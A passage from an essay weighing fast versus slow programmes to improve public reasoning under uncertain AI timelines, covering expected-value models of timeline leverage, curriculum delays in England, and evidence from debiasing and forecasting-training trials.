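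The fast programme also loses some of its effect if the point of no return comes a year before AI arrives. Under the early forecast, its expected effect falls from 28% to 18%, while the slow programme's falls only from 17% to 15% because it was already small.

### If people forget

So far we have assumed that people who learn to reason better keep the whole gain. If each gain instead halves every five years, the slow programme reaches 41% of full effect by 2045 rather than 93%, because earlier trainees forget while it trains new ones. Its expected effect drops from 39% to 21% on the spread-out forecast and from 17% to 10% on the early one.

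If the fast programme is a course that nobody repeats, forgetting lowers its figure too, to 12% on the spread-out forecast and 17% on the early one. Each programme still does better on the same forecast as before. But if the fast programme is software that people keep using, its effect needn't fade, and its 31% beats the slow programme's 21% even on the spread-out forecast. Forgetting therefore matters most when choosing between training a habit and supplying a tool, though someone has to maintain the tool.

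### How long schools take

A five-year lag is an optimistic estimate for schools. The OECD's *What Students Learn Matters* divides the delay in curriculum reform into four parts: the time it takes to recognise that pupils need something new, decide what to do about it, get the change into classrooms, and see its effects.

England is partway through such a reform. In *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work* (2025), the government announced that primary pupils would learn to spot fake news, as part of the first curriculum update in more than a decade. It aimed to publish the new curriculum by spring 2027, giving schools four terms to prepare before teaching began in September 2028. In October 2026, Tes reported that the consultation was late (*National curriculum consultation delayed until 'later this year'*). The consultation opened on 30 November, and the Department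 for Education now plans to publish the curriculum in summer 2027 (*Education for all*, 2026). Teaching is still due to begin in September 2028, so schools will have less time to prepare.

The new curriculum is close to what advocates of better public reasoning want. According to the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul to "equip young people for their fast-changing future"* (2026), pupils will learn to recognise misleading content in primary school and to understand bias in secondary school. But a pupil who is 12 when the lessons start won't turn 18 until about 2034, so where the voting age is 18, the lessons couldn't affect how she votes before then.

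If the lag is eight years instead of five, the slow programme's expected effect, before any forgetting, falls from 39% to 25% on the spread-out forecast and from 17% to 9% on the early one. The fast programme then does better on both forecasts. A new campaign for a reasoning course would probably take even longer, because England is unlikely to rewrite its curriculum again soon after 2028. Fifteen years of growth is also optimistic if the aim is a wiser electorate, because schools add one year group at a time, and fifteen of these make up only about a quarter of people aged 18 to 80. A course for adults avoids most of these delays, since it doesn't depend on a ministry and its students can already vote.

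### Can AI finish the work?

Partial progress on slow research could be useful even if transformative AI arrives next year, because AI systems could continue the work. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) makes this argument in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* about subjects such as decision theory, which might take human researchers decades to turn into practical safety techniques. If AI systems start doing safety research before then, people can tell them to continue a half-finished theory. The better people understand the theory by that point, the better they can direct the work and judge whether it deserves to continue. If they have nothing to hand over, they must rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

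Commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* objected that somebody has to want the research continued, and that AI companies may not spend computing power on ideas their leaders don't respect. One reply was that outsiders could continue the research themselves, because several companies sell access to nearly their best models. Others expected companies to keep more computing power for their own research, or to stop selling their strongest models once these became too dangerous or too profitable to share. The AI must also be trustworthy enough for people to rely on its results. Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines reduce the usefulness of such research by about a factor of ten, and warned that a flawed theory might mislead the AI systems that inherit it. He also wondered whether researchers liked the paper's argument because it let them carry on with what they were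 already doing.

Suppose a research project with the slow programme's timetable keeps a tenth of its full value if AI arrives in 2028. On the early forecast, its expected value rises from 17% to 23%, still below the fast programme's 28%. It would need to keep about 18% of its full value to match the fast programme.

How much a reasoning programme loses if transformative AI arrives before it finishes depends largely on whether its product is written down. An AI system could pick up and improve lesson plans, tests of reasoning and records of who forecast well, but it couldn't form habits of reasoning on people's behalf. If a class is halfway through a course, an AI tutor might teach the other half better than any human could, but the pupils would still have to practise at human speed while the important decisions were being made without them. What they had already learned would still be useful.

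Some people's habits still matter under Nesov's argument, because somebody has to judge which theories to hand over to the AI and notice if it continues them wrongly. Those people would need the skill before the handover, which favours training adults who already do the work over teaching children who might do it one day.

Slow research on reasoning could also produce long-term data that AI can't quickly collect for itself. A commenter on Nesov's essay made this point about ageing research, much of which consists of collecting data on very slow processes. Finding out whether a course still improves people's judgement ten years later likewise takes ten years, however intelligent the researcher is. A trial that trains its first students at the end of 2026 will have two years of follow-up data if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, and nine if it arrives at the end of 2035.

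## Is effort worth more in the worlds where AI comes soon?

Slow programmes take time to have an effect, which is a reason to prefer fast work when AI may come early. People who work on AI risk often give a separate reason to prepare for an early date, even when they consider a later one more likely. They think an hour of effort does more good if AI comes soon, whether the work is fast or slow. They say short timelines have more leverage, where leverage is the expected impact of a unit of effort given that AI arrives at a particular time.

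People who think effort is worth more if AI comes soon usually argue that this scenario is neglected, which Cotton-Barratt already accounted for in the calculation, and that it is more dangerous. If AI arrives in 2028, companies and governments will have had less time to learn how to control it, so there is more risk to reduce.

Danger is the weaker argument, because a situation can be so dangerous that extra work hardly helps. Suppose a piece of research improves the odds of avoiding disaster by a tenth. A 50% chance of avoiding it would rise by 2.4 percentage points, a 90% chance by 0.8 points, and a 5% chance by only 0.5. Work achieves most when success and failure are about equally likely, so the argument holds only if early arrival is dangerous but not nearly hopeless.

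### Three dates and two kinds of impact

In its January 2026 note on short timelines, Forethought accepted that neglect and danger matter but thought people had overlooked reasons on the other side. It compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It set aside how likely each date is.

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it, in a world much like the present one. Most industries outside software will have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement on AI will be in force. After that, AI will probably improve very fast, mainly through better software. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, people will have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above, and China may have taken the lead. If it arrives in 2045, China and the US are about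 equally likely to lead. Progress after automation will probably also be slower than in the 2027 case, which might leave people enough time to put a large amount of human-level AI labour to work on safety.

Forethought then distinguished two ways to improve the long-run future. Takeover impact comes from lowering the chance that AI systems seize control. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better in the cases where they don't. Let S be the probability of avoiding a takeover, and let F be the value of the future if there is no takeover, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is S × F, which gives:

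takeover impact = (increase in S) × F

trajectory impact = (increase in F) × S

Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future without one would be good, and the chance that people keep control affects how much it is worth to improve that future. The usual argument for focusing on short timelines covers how much anyone can increase the chance that people keep control (S), but leaves out how good the future would be if they did (F).

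### What is the future worth without a takeover?

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated F for the three dates. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible, and that four things must go right over roughly the next century to get there. Each probability in the table is conditional on no AI takeover and on success in the rows above it.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
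|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future (F) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

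Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control roughly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if careful reflection would lead the people who hold them close to the right ones. Reflection fails if, for example, people lock in their values too early. Compromise fails if groups with different values can't make deals that would suit them all.

Taylor's estimates of the risk of extreme concentration of power show how a middle date can be best. She put the chance that China gains a lead large enough to dominate the world at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and assumed that such a lead would result in extreme concentration about half the time. The chance of an equally large American lead fell from 85% to 55% to 35%. The risk of a coup if America had that lead fell from 22% to 10% to 7%, partly because slower change gives people time to prepare. For 2027 the total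 risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, mostly from an American coup. For 2035, the middle date, it is about 20%, mostly from China, and for the last date it rises to about 27%.

The estimates of F can help anyone trying to prevent a takeover choose which date to plan for. By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times as much if AI research is automated in 2035 as if it is automated in 2027. She would therefore plan for 2027 only if she could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that case than in the 2035 case. By MacAskill's figures, the ratio is 0.068 ÷ 0.044, which makes the threshold 54%. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. These thresholds assume that the two dates are equally likely. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the required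 cut doubles to about 2.6 or 3.1 points.

Forethought believed that researchers and policymakers who already know the field could plausibly pass the threshold of 29% or 54% and should concentrate on early dates. It was less convinced about funders, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in so short a time. With more time, funders could build organisations gradually and might eventually hire AI workers in large numbers. Forethought advised funders to plan for dates nearer 2035.

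These thresholds are fragile. If we count only concentration of power and other catastrophes, 2035 leads 2027 by just 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Nearly all of the lead comes from the rows about values and reflection, where Taylor described her numbers as "illegible guesses" and MacAskill felt especially unsure about reflection. The total for 2045 on Taylor's figures also seems to be wrong. Her four probabilities multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, and correcting this would cut the lead of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

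Taylor and MacAskill had little confidence in the ranking. Before the exercise, they thought later dates would probably bring better futures. Afterwards, they wrote that using a slightly different model, or making the same estimates on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They thought the main lesson was that the calculation should include F. That is true even though the estimates are poor, but it isn't enough to determine which date to plan for.

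### Does better reasoning only improve the trajectory?

Forethought gave two examples of trajectory impact: preventing coups that rely on AI and "improving societal epistemics", which is close to improving public reasoning. It tentatively advised people who do such work to plan for AI arriving later, such as in 2045. S should be higher in that case, because more people would have worked on safety and slower change would give institutions more warning. Forethought couldn't tell whether the increase in F would be larger or smaller. People who worry about AI would have more knowledge and money, but probably less influence over whoever was building it.

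A higher S can't give later dates a very large advantage, because S can't exceed 100%. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% when automation comes in 2027, the chance for 2045 can be at most 1.67 times as high. Even that advantage could disappear if the work raises F by a percentage of its existing value rather than by a fixed amount. Trajectory impact is then proportional to S × F, and on MacAskill's figures 2045 beats 2035 only if S is at least 58% higher, which is impossible if S for 2035 is already above 63%. Long timelines therefore have a narrow advantage for this kind of work, and only if the increase in F doesn't shrink along with F.

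Better reasoning also probably affects more than F. For simplicity, Forethought assumed that each strategy has only one kind of impact, but noted that many have both. How well a company board decides whether to release a system after ambiguous safety tests could affect the risk of takeover. Forethought also expects that AI tools could improve government decisions before AI research is automated. But keeping the public able to argue productively after superhuman persuasion arrives would mostly affect what people do with a future they already control.

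How much this second kind of impact matters depends on whether we measure improvement in percentage points or in proportion. If better reasoning raised S and F by the same proportion, each would contribute equally, because the value of the future is their product. Equal percentage-point gains favor F, which seems to justify treating better reasoning as trajectory work. Suppose S is 70%. With Taylor's F of 0.21 for 2027, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021 to the value of the future, while raising F by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, more than three times as much. With MacAskill's F of 0.044, the difference is sixteenfold. But raising F from 0.044 to 0.054 improves it by nearly a quarter, whereas raising S from 70% to 71% improves it by less than 2%.

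The classification therefore fits some programmes better than others. Lessons that gradually change what voters value belong mainly under trajectory impact. Training that improves the judgement of people who test, release and regulate AI belongs at least as much under takeover impact. For takeover impact, Forethought favours focusing on AI arriving in two to ten years, so this training can't wait until the 2040s.

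### When will the important decisions come?

Each calculation so far has treated the arrival of some kind of AI as the date that matters. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a post on the blog of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, proposed asking instead when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some of these decisions may have already been made. Others will come just before or after AI becomes able to overpower humanity, and others later, when people decide how to use AI's capabilities.

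tlevin relied on Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for the timing. Greenblatt's forecast implied a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Yet in conversation he endorsed assigning only 15% of the total importance of all decisions to those made before 2029, and 40% to those made after 2036. On this view, a programme that isn't ready when automated research arrives can still make a considerable difference. This is more hopeful than assuming that a point of no return will come before the world looks transformed.

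tlevin then multiplied each share by a weight for leverage. Decisions before 2029 count three times as much as those from 2029 to 2036, and decisions after 2036 count a third as much. Dividing by the total brings the shares back to 100%.

| Period | Share of importance | Weight for leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
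| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

tlevin called the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage", and tried it on someone thinking of taking a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree costs two years of work and makes the graduate 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036, but makes no difference after that. On importance alone, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the weights for leverage, going straight to work scores 90 and the degree still scores 63.

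The degree is the worse option once the weight on the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2, so the case against it doesn't depend on a threefold weight. But the threshold is this low because the two options were close to begin with. A degree that tripled someone's effectiveness would easily be the better option.

The same weights reverse the comparison between the slow and fast programmes in the earlier worked example. Suppose their results for 2028, 2035 and 2045 represent decisions before 2029, from 2029 to 2036 and after 2036. Weighted by importance alone, the slow programme has 49% of its full effect and the fast one 32%. With the weights for leverage, the slow programme has 24% and the fast one 30%. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's dates therefore has to dispute the weights to defend slow work.

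There is plenty to dispute in these weights. tlevin took them from the median answers to a somewhat different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey, called this use of the answers crude and conceded that the weights might be "totally wrong". The survey also dates from 2024, when more than four years remained before 2029. By the end of 2026, two remain. The early cases may be more neglected as a result, but people can also do less about them.

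### Does work for an early date keep its value?

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord drew a different lesson from the uncertainty, arguing that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people from different fields disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable, and most of them have wide ranges themselves. Even Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI soon, had an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

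Being unsure when transformative AI will arrive doesn't justify planning for whichever date is convenient. Ord wrote that a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as though it won't. He wanted governments and academics to do more to prepare for early AI, and he told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. But he suspected that people who already work on AI risk might have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it.

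Ord also thought that many of their plans fit only the present. Nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model. By 2035 the US will have held two more presidential elections, some of today's leading companies may have collapsed, and export controls may have pushed China into making its own advanced chips. Unemployment caused by AI might have changed what voters will accept. A plan that depends on who runs a particular company in 2026 could be useless by then. He also advised people not to make claims that will discredit them if AI comes late.

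Greenblatt wrote the main reply. He agreed with many of Ord's points, apparently including the broad forecast, but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. Besides citing neglect and danger, he argued that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little, and that people think more practically about events that are near. Finally, he argued that work for short timelines generally carries over to long ones, while work for long timelines is less useful if AI comes early.

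A simple model shows how much depends on this last claim. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which is Ord's figure. Work aimed at the early case is worth 1 if AI comes early and a fraction t if it comes late. Work aimed at the late case is worth 1 if AI comes late and 0.1 if it comes early. The expected value is then 0.2 + 0.8t for early work and 0.82 for late work, so early work is worth more only if t is at least 0.78. If success in the early case is worth three times as much, t needs to be only 0.33. With Greenblatt's 50% chance of automated AI research within five years, t needs to be only 0.1, even without the threefold weight.

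So Greenblatt doesn't need his claim about carry-over if his forecast is right, and Ord can accept much of that claim if Ord's forecast is right. Ord would add that the model leaves out how a slow project, given time to finish, can be worth several times as much as a fast one. With equal weight on both cases and Ord's 20%, a late project worth twice as much as an early one would be the better choice however well the early work carried over.

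The claim about carry-over is plausible for most research. Someone who spends 2027 testing AI systems for deception will still have the skill and the colleagues in 2032. Forethought likewise expects people who work on early scenarios to form a community that can move on to other problems. As tlevin observed, researchers preparing for the 2040s have to guess what AI will look like then. Similarly, a claim-checking program that helps an official in 2027 could still help her in 2032, but a school course that begins in 2028 would start too late to help in 2027.

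But haste can also do lasting harm. One objection to Greenblatt is that AI companies have justified joining the race by saying that AI is coming soon and that they would handle it more safely than others, and have then made it come sooner. If so, some work aimed at short timelines does more harm than good if AI comes late. Greenblatt had most sympathy for a different objection, that much of the effort should go into making the future better rather than preventing a takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He accepted neither claim but was very uncertain. His uncertainty matters more for a programme to improve public reasoning than for most other work.

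Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, proposed a compromise. He found the reasons for short timelines a bit stronger and suggested planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That date is roughly early 2029 for Greenblatt and 2033 for Ord. Delaney admitted that a single date is a very simple substitute for the whole range and could mislead someone whose forecast has a long tail.

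### Why people hear so much about early dates

The forecasts people hear most often may not be the most accurate. The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared. A commenter on the post argued that forecasts of early dates spread more easily than forecasts of late ones, for reasons unrelated to strategy. Even if early dates deserve extra attention, the amount they get from being exciting or frightening is unlikely to be the right amount. The commenter proposed discounting that attention completely, then deciding afresh how much extra weight to give early dates.

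Honest forecasters can give the public a biased impression if it hears mainly from those with the earliest dates. The scenario *AI 2027* is an example. Its date was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Many readers remember only the year in the title. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, someone asked whether the group had honestly believed in so short a timeline or had wanted to frighten people, and one member replied that the belief was honest.

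The early dates may still be right. Todd found that AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected, so alarming forecasts may have been more accurate than calm ones even if they spread for bad reasons. But the commenter's argument does rule out using a forecast's popularity as evidence for it. Hearing about 2027 from twenty people who all read the same scenario should count for about as much as hearing it from one of them.

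### How to divide the effort

We can weight each case by multiplying its probability by the amount of good that effort does in it. If AI is equally likely to come early or late, and doubling the effort does four times as much good in the early case as in the late one, the weights are 4 to 1.

If every hour did as much good as the last, all the effort should go to the early case. But the best opportunities usually go first. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, and a share x going to the early case, the total benefit is

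4 ln x + ln(1 − x)

The best split is the one where an extra hour adds the same to both cases, which means 4/x = 1/(1 − x), so x = 0.8. That divides effort 80% to 20%, in proportion to the weights. By the same rule, tlevin's adjusted shares of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% can serve directly as a division of effort. tlevin wasn't sure that the actual division among people working on AI safety was far from these shares.

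Small mistakes in the split do little harm. Because returns are logarithmic, we can express the loss as a cut in total effort. If the best split is 80–20, a 50–50 split is as bad as wasting about 18% of the effort. A 95–5 split is equivalent to wasting 13%, and a 99–1 split to wasting 35%. So funders needn't agree on the exact weights, but they should be wary of giving almost nothing to a plausible case.

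It is easy to count neglect twice. The 4 to 1 weights have to compare what doubling the effort achieves in each case, regardless of current effort. If they instead compare what the next hour achieves, the early case may score higher partly because few people work on it, and that advantage will shrink as more people join. tlevin's weights include neglect, so using them to divide the whole field's effort probably gives the early years too much.

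Future workers are a reason to adjust in the other direction, toward the early case, because they will do much of the work for the late case if AI comes late. Suppose there are 100 units of effort today and later workers will add another 20 to the late case only. To keep the final totals at 4 to 1, today's workers should put 96 units into the early case and 4 into the late one. If later workers add 25 or more, everyone today should work on the early case. Forethought put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At that rate it would be two to six times its present size after eight years, so later workers would easily supply 25 units.

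That argument applies only to work that can wait. If a ten-year study doesn't start in 2027, nobody in 2034 can make up the lost years, or recruit the colleagues who would have joined in 2028. So the best reason to work now on the case where AI comes late is that a particular piece of work can't be put off, and advocates of slow programmes to improve public reasoning need to show that this is true of theirs. This is easier to show for starting a long trial of a course than for teaching the course to everyone.

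One person deciding what to work on needs to know more than the right split for the whole community. If 100 people should divide their effort 80–20 between the early and late cases, it is usually better for 80 of them to work on the early case and 20 on the late one than for everyone to spend one day a week on the late case. One person's work hardly changes the totals, so her returns barely diminish, and she should work wherever her next year would do the most good. If the community already has the right split, an extra year from an average worker is worth the same in both cases, so she should choose based on what she is unusually good at. Delaney expects staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts to concentrate on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

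Worthwhile projects can go unsupported when everyone applies the community's priorities separately. Another commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* imagined funders who all accept the same correct view of which projects matter most. Each funds the few at the top of the list, all of which help if AI comes within ten years. A project that would help only in thirty years gets nothing, although the right division of money would have given it something. A funder can avoid this by finding out what the others already support before choosing. A teacher deciding whether to leave her job for AI policy also needs to know what others are already doing, along with an honest view of which job she would do better.

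## Can adults be trained to reason better, and does it last?

The earlier worked example assumed that both programmes would improve people's reasoning, but real training may not. Courses for adults can start quickly, but they are worth running only if people reason better outside the classroom, and for longer than a few weeks.

A convincing trial has to rule out other explanations for an improvement. People who sign up for a course in reasoning are probably keener on reasoning than people who don't, so the researchers should choose at random who takes it. Some people must get no training, because anyone who takes a similar test twice may do better the second time. The researchers need to test everyone again after some months, on problems unlike those in the lessons. Ideally nobody should realise that the test is about bias, because people who have just watched a film about confirmation bias,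 the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, will be on guard when a psychologist then tests them.

Few of the older trials met these conditions. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) lists their usual weaknesses: poorly motivated students, testing on a single occasion, and often only ten or fifteen minutes of training aimed at one bias. A full statistics course is more realistic, but researchers can rarely assign people to one at random.

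### Why people don't use what they have learned

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) review past work and report that early attempts at training reliably improved reasoning on the subject taught, but often failed on new kinds of problem unless the training was extensive or people knew about the test. One explanation, associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is that people learn to correct a bias when something reminds them of it, and ordinary life has no such reminders.

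Even years of expert practice can improve reasoning in one subject without improving it in others. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gives several examples. When weather forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, but they are overconfident on general knowledge questions. Philosophers with training in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as academics without it. Doctors, like patients, change their minds about a treatment when it is described by its death rate instead of its survival rate. The usual explanation is that people don't notice when an unfamiliar problem has the same structure as a familiar one. Someone who learns in class that small samples are unreliable may not think of it when a new striker scores in his first three matches.

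The main evidence on the other side comes from long courses. Morewedge and colleagues cite 1987 work by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and others, in which statistics courses and graduate study in psychology and medicine seemed to make people use statistics and logic more when they reasoned about everyday problems. The benefit wasn't limited to the brightest students. In a 1990 study of undergraduates, Nisbett and Darrin Lehman found a correlation of only 0.16 between students' admission test scores and how much their reasoning improved, which would explain less than 3% of the variation.

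This is transfer from lectures to daily life, but students choose their own degrees, and those who choose psychology might have improved at statistical thinking anyway. Graduate study also takes years, so anyone who expects transformative AI soon needs to know whether much shorter training can have a similar effect.

### An hour of training against bias

Morewedge and colleagues tested a single short training session in two experiments in Pittsburgh for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. They randomly assigned each person to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour.

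The first experiment covered believing oneself less biased than other people, explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better, and confirmation bias. The second covered three others, including anchoring, in which the first number people hear pulls their later estimates towards it. The videos defined each bias, showed acted examples and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. In the games, players investigated a mystery and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. At the end of each level they learned how biased their decisions had been, then practised on new problems.

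In the first experiment, 243 people finished the laboratory session and 196 of them took an online test eight weeks later. In the second, 238 finished the session and 192 took the follow-up test twelve weeks later. The table shows how much each group's bias fell, on average, from its score before training.

| Training | Delay before last test | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias at last test |
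|---|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 8 weeks | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 8 weeks | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 12 weeks | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 12 weeks | 26% | 19% |

These are big changes for so little teaching, and about three quarters of the games' effect was still there two or three months later. But the experiments had no untrained group, so some of each fall could come from having taken a similar test before. Giving each person a different version of the test each time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The random assignment does establish the difference between game and video. At the last test, that difference was about 15 percentage points in the first experiment and 4 in the second, where it could easily have been chance. If the videos also worked, as they probably did, these figures understate the games' effect.

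The evidence on transfer is odder. The first game taught three kinds of problem that bring out confirmation bias, and the test had six. Straight after the game, people had improved about equally on the taught and untaught kinds, with effect sizes of 0.78 and 0.79 (the average improvement divided by how much people's improvements varied). Eight weeks later, the effect was 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the untaught ones. Morewedge and colleagues take the improvement on untaught problems as a sign that the training generalised. That may be right, but it is hard to see why a lesson would wear off faster on the problems it covered. The gap between taught and untaught problems disappeared once they adjusted for people's starting scores, so it may be noise. Without an untrained group, we also can't tell how much people improved on the untaught problems merely by seeing them again.

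The videos were better than the games at teaching people to recognise and name biases, but the games did much more to reduce bias in people's own answers. In the first experiment, viewers' scores on a test of recognising and naming biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while players' scores rose from 36 to 59. Practice with personal feedback seems to reduce bias more than explanation alone does. That should worry anyone who hopes to improve public reasoning by publicising lists of biases, because such practice is harder to provide through a book or a television programme.

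### A decision in class

Sellier and colleagues tested whether people would use the training when nothing reminded them of it. They gave the first of the two games to graduate business students at HEC Paris. During the same weeks, the students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes. Different staff ran the game and the class, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

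The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launching in cold weather. Each student ran a motor racing team and had to choose between racing, at the risk of an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing, at a large but certain cost. The story and the money on offer favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and seemed inconclusive. Another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

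Of the 108 students who solved the case before playing the game or without ever playing it, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who played it first. The abstract describes trained students as 29% less likely to make the worse choice, but these percentages give a fall of 13 points, or about 19%. If the game caused the difference, it changed the decision of roughly one student in seven or eight.

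That isn't certain, since the students chose their own training sessions. Those who signed up early might already have been more careful, and the trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for that test, grades and other differences, and the effect remained. They also looked only at students who had played the game within a few days of the case, before or after, because these students should be more alike. The gap was larger in this group. Among those who played within a day of the case, 50% of trained students and 86% of untrained students chose to race, but this comparison included only 50 students, and the true gap could be anywhere from 6 to 54 points. Comparing students by when they happened to train is weaker evidence than random assignment, but it is a reasonable substitute.

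The result is also less impressive because some students may simply have become more cautious. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing in their written answers than untrained students did (1.45 on average against 2.07), but hardly any more arguments against it. Sellier and colleagues mention in a footnote that trained students also paid no more attention to temperature, which was the reason to withdraw. They found that lower confidence didn't explain the effect, but confidence in one's answer isn't the same as willingness to take risks. A second case in which the bold choice was right would have separated better reasoning from general caution.

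The second concerns how long the effect lasted. About a third of the trained students solved the case 43 to 52 days after playing, and 63.2% of them chose to race. That isn't significantly different from the 56.8% among students who had played in the previous eleven days, so Sellier and colleagues reported no sign of fading. But it isn't significantly different from the untrained students' 72.2% either. With only 57 students in the later group, the data are consistent with either a lasting effect or none by then.

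PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* cautions that this was a single field experiment and that other researchers need to repeat it in other settings. The game is proprietary, so they can't simply download it. Still, the experiment is a rare case of training on one kind of problem changing decisions on a very different kind without a reminder. The decision it tested also resembles one that people worry about with AI, where a company unsure whether a model is safe has to choose between a release that might go badly wrong and a delay that certainly costs money.

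### Forty-five minutes of probability

Trials that use predictions have an advantage over trials that use puzzles, because nobody, including the researchers, knows the right answer when people take the test. From 2011, IARPA ran a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own volunteers during the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments from the first two years.

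Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until the question closed. Mellers and colleagues graded the forecasts with the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an outcome that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Suppose someone gives Berlusconi a 90% chance of leaving and therefore a 10% chance of staying. If he leaves, the score is

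(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

and if he stays, it is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

Forecasters do best under this rule by giving the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, someone who says 70% scores 0.18 when it happens and 0.98 when it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Someone who exaggerates to 90% gets a worse average of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, the same as someone who says 50%.

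In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to training in probability, training in imagining future scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned people to work alone, see others' forecasts, or discuss the questions in a team. The published analysis leaves out another group, which traded in prediction markets. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events have happened, average several estimates when they could find them, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

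Both kinds of training helped in the first year, and probability training helped more. Probability training helped again in the second year, when the researchers compared it only with no training. The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period a question was open, for questions open at least a month.

| | Year 1, alone | Year 1, in teams | Year 2, alone | Year 2, in teams |
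|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Probability training | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Training lowered these scores by between 8% and 13%. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always gives 55% to the outcome that turns out to be right scores 0.40, and someone who gives it 58% scores 0.36. That gain is modest, but the training takes only 45 minutes per person, so it would be worthwhile for a government that makes thousands of such judgements. Among second-year teams, however, training made no difference in a question's last week, and trained teams did slightly worse in its first week.

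Discussing questions in a team helped about twice as much as training did. In the first year, volunteers who did both scored 0.30, while untrained people working alone scored 0.40. A well-run discussion may therefore help more than an individual lesson, and people don't have to remember it for the benefit to last, because the organisation can keep holding discussions. The best group in the second year was the most accurate 2% of volunteers from the first, whom the researchers put together in teams of twelve. These "superforecasters" scored 0.19, although that reflects their selection for ability as well as what they learned from each other.

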